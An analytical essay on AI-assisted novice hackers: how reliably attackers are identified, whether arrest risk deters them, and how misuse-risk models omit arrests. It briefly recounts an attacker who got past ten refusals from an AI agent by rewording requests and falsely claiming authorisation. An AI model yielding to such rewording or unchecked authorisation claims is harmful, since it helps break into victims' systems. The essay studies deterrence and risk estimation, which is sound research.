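Here *π* is the share of searches in which the right person is among the candidates. In those searches, *R* (recall) is how often the system names the right person, and *W* is how often it names the wrong one. *F* is how often it names someone when the right person is not among the candidates. With invented values of 45% for *R* and 0.5% for both *W* and *F*, precision is 99% if the right person is always among the candidates. If that is true of only one search in 100, precision falls to 47%, so more than half of the people named are innocent.

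A stricter threshold can restore precision but lowers recall. In the Reddit test, the researchers estimate that the system could still find about 9% of findable users at 90% precision, even if only one user in 10,000 had a match.

The people in these tests were probably easier to find than most offenders. The Hacker News users had published their own identities, and Lermen and colleagues accept that this may inflate recall. They argue that the rate of false matches should still hold elsewhere. That seems less likely to hold for criminals, because the test subjects were not trying to mislead anyone. The user in the Korean bank case gave details that implied two different ages, and a system that relied on the wrong one could match the account to a stranger with high confidence.

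AI can also suggest which known group carried out an attack. In *AURA* (2025), the best model picked the right group from more than 150 on its first guess 63% of the time, and the best result for naming the right country was 83%. The published percentages are consistent with a test of only 30 cases. If the test was that small, the true rate for groups could plausibly be anywhere from about 45% to 78%. Reports on some of the attacks may also have been in the models' training data.

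### Confident mistakes

Balassone and colleagues cite research by Mezzi and colleagues, who found that language models' attributions were inconsistent and overconfident, especially when the models had few labelled examples.

Analysts can become overconfident by counting one clue twice. Suppose Chinese-language files and a Chinese-made tool each multiply the odds that the operator is Chinese by five. If the clues are independent, an analyst who started at 50% should now be 96% confident. But if the files came with the tool, they add no evidence, and the analyst should be only 83% confident. AI tools make this mistake easier to make because one download can supply code, instructions and techniques that look like separate evidence.

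A detailed log can produce the same false confidence if two people shared the installation, as the developer and the attacker did in the "recon this" case. The best protection is evidence from a different source, such as a payment record or a witness.

### Naming a person and blaming a state

In *Attribution of Malicious Cyber Incidents* (2016), Lin distinguishes several kinds of attribution and argues that the relevant kind depends on the decision-maker's goal. Finding the party ultimately responsible raises legal and political questions that technical evidence can't settle.

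The WhisperGate attack on Ukrainian government bodies in January 2022 shows how hard it can be to attribute an attack to anything more specific than a country. *The Attribution Story of WhisperGate* (Adamov and Carlsson, 2025) describes how security companies' attributions changed over time. The evidence points strongly to Unit 29155 of Russia's military intelligence service, but some of it overlaps with another unit of the same service. ChatGPT got better at choosing between the two units after the researchers gave it more threat intelligence or training, so it relied partly on work that people had already done.

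Identifying an attacker may not reveal who ordered the attack. *Dark models* (Kang Lee, 2026) describes a Chinese contractor group that scanned and broke into American government networks. The group was run by a company whose clients included China's Ministry of State Security and its army. Identifying one of the company's programmers would not show which client, if any, had ordered a particular break-in. Investigators would need contracts, payment records or messages to show that, and AI does little to replace such evidence.

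Governments need high confidence before they bring indictments or impose sanctions, according to ORF America, and they may keep an attribution secret for political reasons. Police pursuing a novice have a simpler task, because they must prove who did it but usually don't need to find a sponsor. They could still struggle at the start if the skill shown in an attack no longer helps identify the attacker. If a novice's attack looks like a state operation, the case may go to an intelligence agency that wants to watch the attacker, and nobody may look for a novice who could have been arrested.

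## Whether the risk of arrest deters novice attackers

A novice who leaves a résumé or a home address among the attack files gives police a good chance of making an arrest, but the arrest comes after the break-in. The risk of arrest can deter novices only if they believe in it beforehand, and those who leave such identifying details behind probably aren't thinking about the police.

### Certainty, speed and severity

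Deterrence theory holds that people offend less when they expect punishment to be certain, quick and severe. NSI (2024) ranks likelihood as the strongest influence on behaviour, then speed, then severity. Nagin, in *Deterrence*, finds evidence that likely arrest deters people, but little evidence on whether likely imprisonment after an arrest does. He is less sure about the effect of speed, which is hard to measure.

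A simple model shows why likelihood might matter more than severity:

expected cost of offending = *p* × (*A* + *S*)

Here *p* is the chance of arrest as the offender sees it, *A* is the cost to them of the arrest itself, such as losing a job or their family's respect, and *S* is the cost of the sentence. Suppose someone puts *A* at $15,000, *S* at $5,000 and *p* at 2%. The expected cost is $400. Doubling *p* raises it to $800, but doubling *S* raises it only to $500. Nagin offers the informal costs of arrest, *A*, as one explanation for the research findings.

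Studies of young people also suggest that harsher sentences add little deterrence. Nagin describes an analysis of Florida crime records that found no clear drop in offending at 18, when penalties rise sharply. *Studying Deterrence Among High-Risk Adolescents* (Loughran, Brame and colleagues, 2015) reports on 1,354 young offenders tracked for seven years. Those sent to an institution later averaged 1.2 arrests a year, compared with 0.63 for those on probation, but the difference essentially disappeared once the researchers compared people with similar backgrounds. Reoffending did depend on how certain the young people thought arrest was. Most had committed serious violent, property or drug offences, so they may not resemble teenage hackers.

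### Real and perceived risk

Because *p* is the offender's own estimate, a rise in the real chance of arrest deters offenders only once they notice it. Criminologists disagree about how often they do. *Arrested Development* argues that none of the studies testing the link had found that perceived risk follows real risk. Crime and Justice Research Alliance's *Gary Kleck* describes a survey of 1,500 adults in 54 American urban counties, in which people in counties with more police thought arrest slightly less likely.

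*Sanction risk perceptions, coherence, and deterrence*, however, describes an experiment in which 1,919 people watched videos filmed from the driver's seat of a speeding car. Their estimates of the risk of punishment varied widely but did reflect the conditions in the videos. Apel concludes in *Sanctions, Perceptions, and Crime* that people know the penalties imperfectly but notice changes in enforcement, especially for offenses they commit themselves.

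Both sides could be right if people judge risk mainly from what they can see. Drivers can see police on the road, but county residents can't see the arrest rate. Nagin thinks police deter crime mostly by being visibly present. When German soldiers arrested the entire Danish police force in 1944, street robbery rose sharply but fraud was less affected. Hacking is more like fraud in this respect, since attackers don't see patrols anyway.

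Offenders' own experience can change their estimate of the risk of arrest. Anwar and Loughran (2011), in *Testing a Bayesian learning theory of deterrence among serious juvenile offenders*, found that people arrested for a crime raised their estimate by 6.3 percent compared with people who committed the crime and weren't arrested. Less experienced offenders responded more strongly. A first arrest might therefore raise a novice attacker's estimate considerably, but by then an AI agent may have broken into dozens of companies for them.

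A small rise in the perceived risk of arrest may not deter novice attackers. According to The Chronicle of Social Change's *Deterrence Research is a Selling Point for Juvenile Justice Community Programs*, young offenders who saw little risk of arrest did not offend less when their estimate of that risk rose.

Poor operational security makes arrest more likely, but it is a weak deterrent because the added risk falls mostly on the people least aware of it. Attackers who recognise the danger of leaving their name in a log can delete the log or give up hacking, which leaves the higher risk to those who don't recognise it and so aren't deterred.

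### Warnings to intruders

The most direct experiments on hackers used computers that researchers had set up for intruders to attack. Maimon and colleagues (2014), in *Restrictive Deterrent Effects of a Warning Banner in an Attacked Computer System*, ran two such experiments, one with 86 computers and 1,058 intrusions and the other with 502 computers and 3,768 intrusions. Some of the computers showed intruders a warning once they got in. The warning shortened their visits but didn't make them leave at once or break in less often.

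Later results were weaker. *The effect of a surveillance banner in an attacked computer system* (Wilson, Maimon and colleagues, 2015) found that a surveillance message made intruders less likely to type commands during longer first visits. Another experiment, described in the Crime and Justice Research Alliance's *David Maimon*, found no significant effect on whether intruders explored the system or changed file permissions.

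Critics have also pointed out that some of the intruders may have been automated programs, which can't fear arrest. AI agents make this problem worse, because a novice who types "recon this" and leaves the agent to work may never see the banner. The agent might stop or report the warning to its user, but the banner experiments didn't test either possibility.

### Customers of attack-for-hire sites

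People who use booters, websites that sell denial-of-service attacks, are a closer comparison for AI-assisted novices. These attacks flood a target with traffic to knock it offline. For a few dollars a month, a booter lets someone with almost no skill launch an attack, often against an opponent in an online game.

*Booting the Booters* (Collier, Thomas and colleagues, 2019) counted attacks each week from June 2016 to April 2019, identified five significant drops below the expected trend, and matched them to events.

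| Event | Fall in attacks | Duration |
|---|---|---|
| HackForums, a hacking forum, closes its booter section, October 2016 | 30% | 13 weeks |
| Sentencing of an operator linked to the vDOS booter, December 2017 | 24% | 3 weeks |
| Police seize Webstresser, the largest booter, and arrest its alleged administrators, April 2018 | 21% | 3 weeks |
| Sentencing over the Mirai attack software, and other events, October 2018 | 40% | 8 weeks |
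| FBI seizes 15 booter web addresses and announces three arrests, December 2018 | 32% | 10 weeks |

This table includes only events that coincided with a drop, so it makes sentencing look more consistently effective than it was. Several other sentencings in the period had no significant effect, including that of a British booter operator who was given two years in April 2017. Collier and colleagues concluded that court cases had no consistent effect. An international operation against booter customers in December 2016 led to 34 arrests and 101 cautions, but its effect is harder to judge because it fell within the 13 weeks after the forum closure.

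The seizures had clearer effects, but these don't measure deterrence, since the seizures could have reduced attacks without frightening anyone, simply by leaving customers unable to find a working site. *DDoS Hide & Seek* (Kopp, Santanna and colleagues, 2019), which studied the December 2018 seizures with different data, also found only a temporary fall in attack traffic.

Police tried again on a larger scale in December 2022, seizing 49 web addresses, and seized 13 more in May 2023. *Assessing the Aftermath* (Vu, Kristoff and colleagues, 2025) found that attacks fell by 20–40% after the first wave but recovered within about six weeks. Some of the fall may have been the usual Christmas dip. The second wave had no clear effect.

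British police also set up fake booters, which attracted 7,001 visits in two months and warned people who registered. Vu and colleagues saw more talk of arrest on HackForums, and fewer claims that booters were legal, than five years earlier. Of the 48 booters seized in the first wave, 23 never returned, and some of their operators had written that they wanted to leave the business. So the campaign seems to have changed some people's view of the risk, although the total number of attacks soon recovered. New customers and sites may have replaced those it scared off.

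### Police advertising

Advertising is a better test of deterrence because it leaves the attack services, known as booters, running. From late December 2017 to June 2018, the UK's National Crime Agency bought Google adverts telling young people who searched for booters that the attacks were illegal. Collier and colleagues found that attacks on British targets stopped rising, while attacks on American targets continued to rise.

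*The effect of online ad campaigns on DDoS-attacks* (Moneva and Leukfeldt, 2023) tested seven later campaigns in six European countries, using similar European countries without campaigns for comparison. Five had no significant effect. Attacks fell by 36% during the Portuguese campaign but rose by 30% during one of the two Dutch campaigns. If none of the campaigns had any effect and the tests were independent, the chance of at least one significant result would still be 30% (1 − 0.95⁷).

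The measurements could have missed a modest benefit from the adverts, because many of the attacks on a country come from abroad, where nobody sees them. In the records of one booter, 48% of attacks on Dutch targets came from the Netherlands. If the adverts had stopped a fifth of those, total attacks on Dutch targets would have fallen by only about 10%.

British police were also visiting suspected customers at home in this period, which may explain why only the British campaign seemed to work so well. A visit is much harder to dismiss than an advert, and a teenager's parents will probably hear about it. The visits may have had more effect than the adverts, or the two may have worked together.

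### How AI-assisted novices might differ

Collier and colleagues think the British adverts worked by undermining a common belief that using a booter was harmless and effectively legal. They doubt that the adverts worked by making customers calculate the risk of arrest. Someone who uses AI to break into computer systems may have fewer misconceptions for police to correct. The "recon this" attacker kept telling his agents that he had authorisation, so he evidently knew that authorisation mattered.

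Using an agent could still make a crime feel less serious, since the user types a short instruction and the software breaks in. The crime could also feel less traceable, because the conversation seems private. Both ideas are conjecture. The operators who disguised their connections and then told Claude where they worked fit the second idea, but their behaviour doesn't show how risky they thought the crime was.

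Novices who learn from a chatbot may have no criminal contacts. HackForums users warned each other about the fake police sites, and a person working alone would miss such warnings. But that person would also miss other users' encouragement. Collier and colleagues suggest that closing the forum's booter section helped partly because users had reinforced each other's habits there. It isn't obvious which effect is larger.

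Age also matters, since several of the suspects in Japan were under 18. One said he enjoyed finding vulnerabilities, and another reportedly wanted attention for a sophisticated crime. Such rewards come quickly, while the arrests came months later. The Dutch programme Hack_Right and the UK's Cyber Choices try to steer young people towards legal security work. That seems sensible for someone motivated by curiosity, because legal work can satisfy the curiosity that a threat of arrest would have to outweigh.

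Other novices live where arrest is unlikely. In *Cybercrime Deterrence and International Legislation*, Hui, Kim and Wang studied denial-of-service attacks in 106 countries on 177 days between 2004 and 2008. Enforcing the Convention on Cybercrime, a treaty that helps countries cooperate, reduced attacks by at least 11.8%. Enforcement had no similar effect in countries that opted out of the treaty's provisions on international cooperation. According to HKUST (2017), the treaty also displaced attacks to countries that hadn't joined. These results suggest that at least some attackers respond to the prospect of cross-border policing. However, the data are old, and attackers who hire a booter or direct an AI agent may know less about such policing.

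### Publicised arrests and warnings from AI companies

Potential attackers learn from news of an arrest that police can find people like them, but they may also learn that the method works. Coverage of the Seoul data thefts conveyed both messages, with headlines saying that anyone could now hack. Collier and colleagues cite research in which publicity about a harsh sentence appeared to increase sales on online drug markets. Whether news of AI hacking has a similar effect is unknown, but police could reasonably emphasize the arrest more than the power of the tool.

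An AI company can target a warning more precisely than a newspaper or a search advert can. Most people who search for a booter may never attack anyone, but an AI company can sometimes see that a user is already inside a victim's network. When it refuses to help, the company could mention the law and a possible police report.

Ordinary refusals don't seem to have frightened the "recon this" attacker, who received ten of them and reworded his requests. He may have treated them as a technical obstacle. A warning about prosecution might have had more effect, although the banner experiments suggest warnings are more likely to shorten an intrusion than to prevent it.

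A company could test whether the risk of arrest deters novices by randomly giving some users a plain refusal and others a refusal with a legal warning, then comparing how many continued with the attack. The company would have more trouble finding out whether those who stopped had given up or moved to another model. Some attackers might respond to the warning by becoming more careful, which would make them harder to catch but no less harmful. Honest security testers would also receive some of the warnings.

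AI companies may not need to reveal exactly what they monitor. Loughran and colleagues suggest that uncertainty about the chance of detection can itself deter young offenders. But a threat to report users to the police would lose credibility if users learned that companies almost never did so.

### More offenders and the same number of investigations

Poor operational security should make each investigation more likely to succeed. Whether it also raises the average offender's chance of arrest depends on how many offenders the police have time to investigate:

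chance of arrest = investigations × share that lead to an arrest ÷ offenders

As an invented example, suppose there are 1,000 offenders, and police can investigate 100 of them a year. Half of the investigations succeed. AI then triples the number of offenders, while the number of investigations stays the same.

| Situation | Offenders | Investigations | Share that succeed | Arrests | Chance of arrest |
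|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before AI | 1,000 | 100 | 50% | 50 | 5.0% |
| Three times the offenders, equally careful | 3,000 | 100 | 50% | 50 | 1.7% |
| Three times the offenders, less careful | 3,000 | 100 | 80% | 80 | 2.7% |
| Three times the offenders, every investigation succeeds | 3,000 | 100 | 100% | 100 | 3.3% |

In the third row, police make 60% more arrests, yet each offender's chance of arrest falls by almost half. Even if every investigation succeeded, that chance would stay below the original 5%. Returning to 5% would require the success rate of investigations to triple, which is possible only if no more than a third of them succeeded at first.

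Careless offenders might also take less time to investigate. If police could handle 200 cases a year instead of 100, and 80% of those cases led to an arrest, they would arrest 160 people and the chance of arrest would be 5.3%. A log containing a name and address could save months of work, and police can use AI too. But requests to foreign authorities take time even when police know the suspect's name, and a novice who attacks many companies may leave far more evidence for police to read.

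The fall from 5% to 2.7% might have little immediate effect on deterrence, because most novices wouldn't know either figure. It would matter more for stopping people who had already started. At the end of the year, 950 offenders remain free in the first row and 2,920 in the third.

The average chance of arrest can also differ from the chance each group faces. Suppose the 2,000 newcomers are careless novices, and police spend all 100 investigations on them because those cases are easiest. If 80% of the investigations succeed, a novice's chance of arrest is 4%, not much below the original 5%. The 1,000 established offenders now have no chance of arrest, and they are probably more likely than the novices to notice that their risk has changed.

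## What poor operational security means for estimates of misuse risk

The future harm that an arrest prevents depends on how fast the attacker works, how soon the arrest comes and whether the attacker would have attacked again. Most published estimates of misuse risk do not account for these factors separately.

### How risk models treat arrest

Researchers usually estimate the yearly harm from one type of attack by multiplying four numbers:

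expected harm = attackers × attempts per attacker × chance of success × harm per success

Suppose 300 people each make 30 extortion attempts a year, 5% of the attempts succeed, and each success costs the victim $50,000. The expected harm is $22.5 million a year. If AI doubled the number of attackers, the attempts each one makes, and the success rate, the expected harm would be eight times as large, or $180 million. The blog post *Quantitative AI risk assessment* explains that counting attackers and attempts separately shows whether AI brings in new people or lets existing attackers do more.

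*Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (Murray, Quarks and colleagues, 2025) applied this method to nine kinds of attack, from an amateur's phishing emails to espionage by a leading state. The researchers estimated each factor without AI, mainly from historical data, and then with AI that could solve certain hacking tasks. Nine human experts made the estimates with AI for one scenario, ransomware against small businesses. For the other eight, a language model playing five invented experts made them. In seven of the nine scenarios, the AI of late 2025 increased the expected harm. The researchers advise against basing decisions on the exact numbers.

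The four factors don't include the chance that police identify or arrest the attacker. Estimators raised the subject only when explaining their numbers. The human experts discussed whether ransomware groups would want to attack much more often if that drew attention, and found this hard to account for. The simulated experts also argued that more attempts would increase an attacker's risk of attribution. Fear of arrest may therefore already lower the estimated number of attempts, but nobody can tell by how much.

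The historical data also reflect some arrests. Kivimäki's theft from Vastaamo, for instance, is one of the examples for the data-theft scenario. But the models give users no way to adjust the chance of arrest if AI makes attackers faster or more careless. Murray and colleagues come close to this problem in their limitations, where they write that an attacker may leak identifying information during a break-in and still carry on. Their model records this as a plain success.

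*Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (Anterola, Ball and colleagues, 2026) uses a similar equation and adds a factor for how a company releases its model. The factor is 1 for public access through the company's own service, and it can be higher for open-weight models, partly because users can remove the safeguards. It could also be set higher because the developer of an open-weight model has no prompts to give the police, though the researchers don't mention this.

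### Capability thresholds

AI companies' safety frameworks set capability thresholds, the levels of model ability at which a company has to add safeguards. Anterola and colleagues reproduce three companies' cyber thresholds. OpenAI's "High" level covers models that can automate complete attacks on reasonably well-defended targets, or automate the discovery and exploitation of useful vulnerabilities. Microsoft's threshold, which *Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats* (2026) quotes, is more relevant to novices because it applies when a model gives a low- to medium-skilled person meaningful help with highly disruptive or destructive attacks. Neither threshold mentions the attacker's chance of being identified or arrested.

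Google DeepMind's threshold depends on whether a model's help would lead to "additional expected harm at severe scale". An estimate of expected harm could account for arrests, since attackers who stay free longer do more damage. However, the *Gemini 3 Pro FSF Report* describes the company's cyber risk modelling as focused on how much a model could reduce the cost of carrying out high-impact attacks.

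Anthropic's policy once listed "hard-to-detect network intrusions" among the abilities that might need a threshold. That wording referred to detecting the intrusion rather than identifying the attacker, and Anthropic dropped the whole category in February 2026.

Under its *Preparedness Framework*, OpenAI considers its own safeguards when it judges how likely severe harm is. Monitoring and bans can stop an attacker without an arrest, so the estimate could include part of the effect of poor opsec. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reported in August that the company was rewriting the framework.

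### How many victims an attacker reaches

A simple model shows what these estimates miss. Suppose an attacker hits *r* victims a month. Each month there is a chance *h* that something stops them regardless of their pace. They might lose interest, or police might arrest them for another crime, as happened to two of the Japanese teenagers. Each victim adds a further chance *q*, because every break-in leaves traces and gives one more organisation a reason to complain. Then:

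monthly chance of stopping = *h* + *qr*

expected months at large = 1 / (*h* + *qr*)

expected victims = *r* / (*h* + *qr*)

The second line follows from the first because an event with a constant 10% chance each month takes ten months to happen on average. The third multiplies that time by the attacker's pace. Since *h* is above zero, the result is always less than *r*/(*qr*), or 1/*q*. If one victim in 200 leads to the attacker being stopped, the attacker will reach fewer than 200 victims on average, however fast they work.

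The table uses invented values of 2% for *h* and 0.5% for *q*. The two paces are roughly those of the Seoul suspect before and after he adopted AI agents.

| Victims per month | Monthly chance of stopping | Expected months at large | Expected victims | Expected victims if arrest takes six more months |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2.5 | 3.25% | 31 | 77 | 92 |
| 40 | 22% | 4.5 | 182 | 422 |

Without the delay, a 16-fold increase in pace leads to only 2.4 times as many victims, because the faster attacker lasts about a seventh as long. These are averages. Half of the faster attackers would stop before about 126 victims, and one in ten would pass 400.

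The model assumes that the attacker's pace and both chances stay constant, and that an attacker who stops never starts again. Real attackers come back after bans. Their traces also accumulate, as Kivimäki's did, so the chance of arrest may rise the longer they stay active. That would shorten slow careers the most, and the table would understate how much a faster pace adds.

The link between pace and time at large also affects the standard risk models, because the number of active attackers depends on how long each one lasts. Suppose ten people start attacking every month. At the slower pace of 2.5 victims a month, about 308 attackers would be active at any time, and they would hit about 770 victims a month. If AI raised everyone's pace to 40 victims a month, the total would at first rise to about 12,300 a month. But attackers would now last only 4.5 months on average, so the number active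 would fall to about 45 and the number of victims to about 1,800 a month. A researcher who changed only the pace in the model would still predict 12,300, so their long-run estimate would be nearly seven times too high.

A commenter on *Quantitative AI risk assessment* doubted that multiplying such factors teaches us much, and thought asking experts about the result directly would be more informative. That criticism has some force, since the factors in the example aren't independent. But if an expert gave only a total, nobody could check whether they had allowed for arrests. Adding the missing link to the model seems better than giving up on the factors.

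### When arrest is slow or impossible

The last column of the table adds a six-month delay between the attacker's exposure and arrest, during which the attacker carries on at full pace. It applies the delay to every kind of stop, which is too pessimistic because someone who loses interest stops at once. If the delay applied only to stops caused by a victim, and nobody quit during it, the totals would be about 83 and 400.

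If police take six months to act, 1/*q* no longer limits the total number of victims. The faster attacker hits 240 victims in those six months, so even if the first victim exposed them, they would do far more damage than the slower attacker, whose expected total is 92. Without the delay, *q* would only have to rise from 0.5% to 1.25% to bring the faster attacker's total down to 77. Carelessness can therefore cancel out the extra speed only if police act quickly.

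Some attackers live where police are unlikely to arrest them. If only one exposure in ten led to an arrest, the effective *q* would be 0.05%. The slower attacker could then expect 118 victims and the faster one 1,000, before adding any delay. Seizing servers or banning accounts could still interrupt them, but they might be able to start again.

This kind of protection can disappear after a damaging enough attack. Halstead and Righetti (2026) note in *Assessing the Risk of AI-Enabled Computer Worms* that Russia rarely prosecutes cybercriminals but arrested members of the DarkSide group after its attack on Colonial Pipeline, an American fuel pipeline company, caused a diplomatic incident. Experienced criminals know this, and one ransomware group avoided certain sectors for that reason. A novice who lets an AI agent choose the targets might provoke such an incident by accident.

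### When more people attack

A large number of novices can raise the overall harm even if poor opsec keeps each novice's victim count low. Suppose 100 established attackers each hit 40 victims a month, with the same *h* and *q* as before and no delay. Together they can expect about 18,200 victims before they stop. Suppose AI then brings in 400 novices who work at the same pace but are four times as likely to be exposed by each victim, so *q* is 2%. Each novice can expect about 49 victims, but together they add 19,500, which more than doubles the total.

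If the newcomers also kept the police busy enough to halve *q* for the established group, each established attacker could expect 333 victims instead of 182, which adds about 15,000 victims across the group. The example treats the number of newcomers as fixed because there is only weak evidence that beginners respond to a small change in the risk of arrest.

### A single attack

If someone plans a single attack, arresting them prevents harm only if police do it before the attack. This matters even when the attack isn't large. Once Kivimäki had published the Vastaamo patients' records, for example, no arrest could make them private again.

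Halstead and Righetti study a much larger danger, computer worms that spread by themselves and destroy or encrypt data. They estimate that NotPetya, a worm that Russia launched against Ukraine in 2017, caused about $10 billion in damage. At the earlier figure of $50,000 per victim, the faster attacker's 182 victims would lose about $9 million in total. About 1,100 such attackers would together do as much damage as NotPetya.

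Halstead and Righetti's risk model accounts for punishment. It multiplies the chance that someone is able to launch such a worm by the chance that someone is willing to and by the damage, and it counts "criminal repercussions" as a reason to be unwilling. But only one person needs to be willing, and Halstead and Righetti assume there are about a million hobbyist hackers. They estimate a 99% chance each year that at least one of them would launch a worm if they could.

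The calculation below shows why deterrence has so little effect on that figure. If *N* people are able to launch a worm and each is willing with probability *w*, independently of the others, then:

chance that at least one is willing = 1 − (1 − *w*)^*N*

| People able to do it | One in 100,000 willing | Half of those deterred |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000,000 | more than 99.9% | 99.3% |
| 10,000 | 9.5% | 4.9% |

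By giving more people the ability to carry out an attack, AI could weaken the protection that deterrence now gives, even if the fear of arrest stayed the same. Deterring half of the willing people nearly halves the risk when few have the ability, but makes almost no difference when a million do.

Organised criminals may be easier to deter because they want to stay in business. The Conficker worm of 2008 infected around ten million systems and attracted so much attention that the Ukrainian group behind it found it "too hot to use" for a major attack. Halstead and Righetti put the yearly chance that any team of ten experienced hackers would be willing to launch a data-destroying worm at 4%. The median estimate was 60% among the experts they surveyed, only four of whom answered, and 90% among the forecasters. Halstead and Righetti also point out that some terrorist groups might not care about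 punishment, although they know of no major worm attack by terrorists.

If attackers accept capture, or need only one attack, their poor opsec helps defenders only if it gives them away during preparation. In the AI scenario that Halstead and Righetti put to their survey group, a quarter of moderately skilled hackers could develop the necessary exploit in three months of full-time work. If an AI company or the police had a 10% chance of noticing the plan each month, they would discover it in time in 27% of cases (1 − 0.9³). If a better model cut the work to a week, the attack would be easier and the chance of discovering it in time would fall to about 2%.

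The blog post *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* argues, more optimistically, that people will probably notice small-scale misuse before large-scale misuse happens, at least with models that a company can withdraw. That is plausible for attackers who build up gradually, as extortionists tend to. It is less reassuring about attackers whose first attack is large-scale, or about open-weight models, which nobody can recall.

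### Whether it is safe to count on mistakes

One objection to including arrests in a risk estimate is that, as their tools improve, attackers may stop making the mistakes that get them arrested. An estimate of *q* from known cases would also probably be too high because of the selection effect.

Under the formula, careful attackers last longer and do most of the damage, so the second problem is worse than it may seem. Suppose half of all attackers have a *q* of 2%, the other half have a *q* of 0.05%, and all of them hit 40 victims a month.

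| Group | *q* | Expected victims per attacker |
|---|---|---|
| Careless half | 2% | 49 |
| Careful half | 0.05% | 1,000 |
| True average of the two groups | – | 524 |
| Estimate from the average *q* | 1.025% | 93 |

A researcher who knew the average value of *q* exactly would still underestimate the harm by a factor of more than five. The careful half of attackers accounts for 95% of the victims but would account for few of the early arrests. A hundred well-documented blunders would therefore be weak evidence of the total harm if a modest number of careful attackers had not been caught.

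I think the objection is right about decisions to release a model. A company shouldn't release a more dangerous model on the grounds that its worst users will probably get caught, particularly when one attack could be enough. The flat evasion scores of 2026 don't change this, because they don't measure whether police can find the user.

Leaving arrests out can also mislead people making other decisions. A government choosing between faster investigations and better defences needs to know how many victims each would spare, but in a model without arrests, faster investigations have no value. Researchers could publish two estimates, one with arrests and one without. A company could use the estimate without arrests to set its safeguards, and a police force could use the difference between the two to argue for more investigators.

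### Reporting the two kinds of uplift

Research on other weapons offers a partial template. *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (Gupta, Mohanty and colleagues, 2026) tested whether an AI model helped non-experts plan chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear attacks. The 527 participants produced plans with the model, with ordinary internet access, or first without the model and then with it. One panel of experts scored the science in the plans. A second panel, with backgrounds in areas such as terrorism research and law enforcement, scored the operational side, including the chance that security forces would stop the plot at each stage.

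The technical and operational scores often did not rise together. In the chemical scenario, for instance, the model produced no technical uplift, but its help with revising existing plans came close to the threshold for operational uplift. Gupta and colleagues conclude that the two "require separate analysis". Their overall verdict still combines them, because a large enough gain on any single technical or operational measure can count as uplift.

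The study also scored written plans and assessed only whether someone would stop the plot. That criterion suits a single catastrophic attack, but an evaluator of hacking would also need to know whether investigators could identify the attacker afterwards and how long that would take.

Such an evaluator could report the change in *r* as capability uplift and the fall in *q* as opsec uplift, then show their separate and combined effects. The next table does this with the earlier inputs and no delay, assuming AI also halves *q*.

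| What AI changes | *r* | *q* | Monthly chance of stopping | Expected victims |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 2.5 | 0.5% | 3.25% | 77 |
| Capability only | 40 | 0.5% | 22% | 182 |
| Opsec only | 2.5 | 0.25% | 2.6% | 95 |
| Both | 40 | 0.25% | 12% | 333 |

Better opsec helps a fast attacker much more than a slow one. Halving *q* adds 18 victims at the slower pace and 151 at the faster one. An evaluator who tested opsec only on slow, cautious attacks could therefore dismiss an improvement that would greatly help an attacker using agents.

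The evaluator would also have to say whether the chance of identification is per victim or per month. In the last row, AI has halved the risk from each victim, yet the attacker's monthly chance of stopping is almost four times what it was without AI. An evaluator could therefore correctly report that AI had improved opsec, based on the risk per victim, or that it had made opsec worse, based on the risk per month.

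Measuring *q* directly would take a very large trial, with about 9,400 simulated victims in each group to have an 80% chance of telling 0.5% from 0.25%. A more practical trial would have investigators try to name participants with made-up identities, and would record how long each identification took and how many victims the attacker had reached by then. A future version of the RAND trial could add these measurements to its hacking scores.
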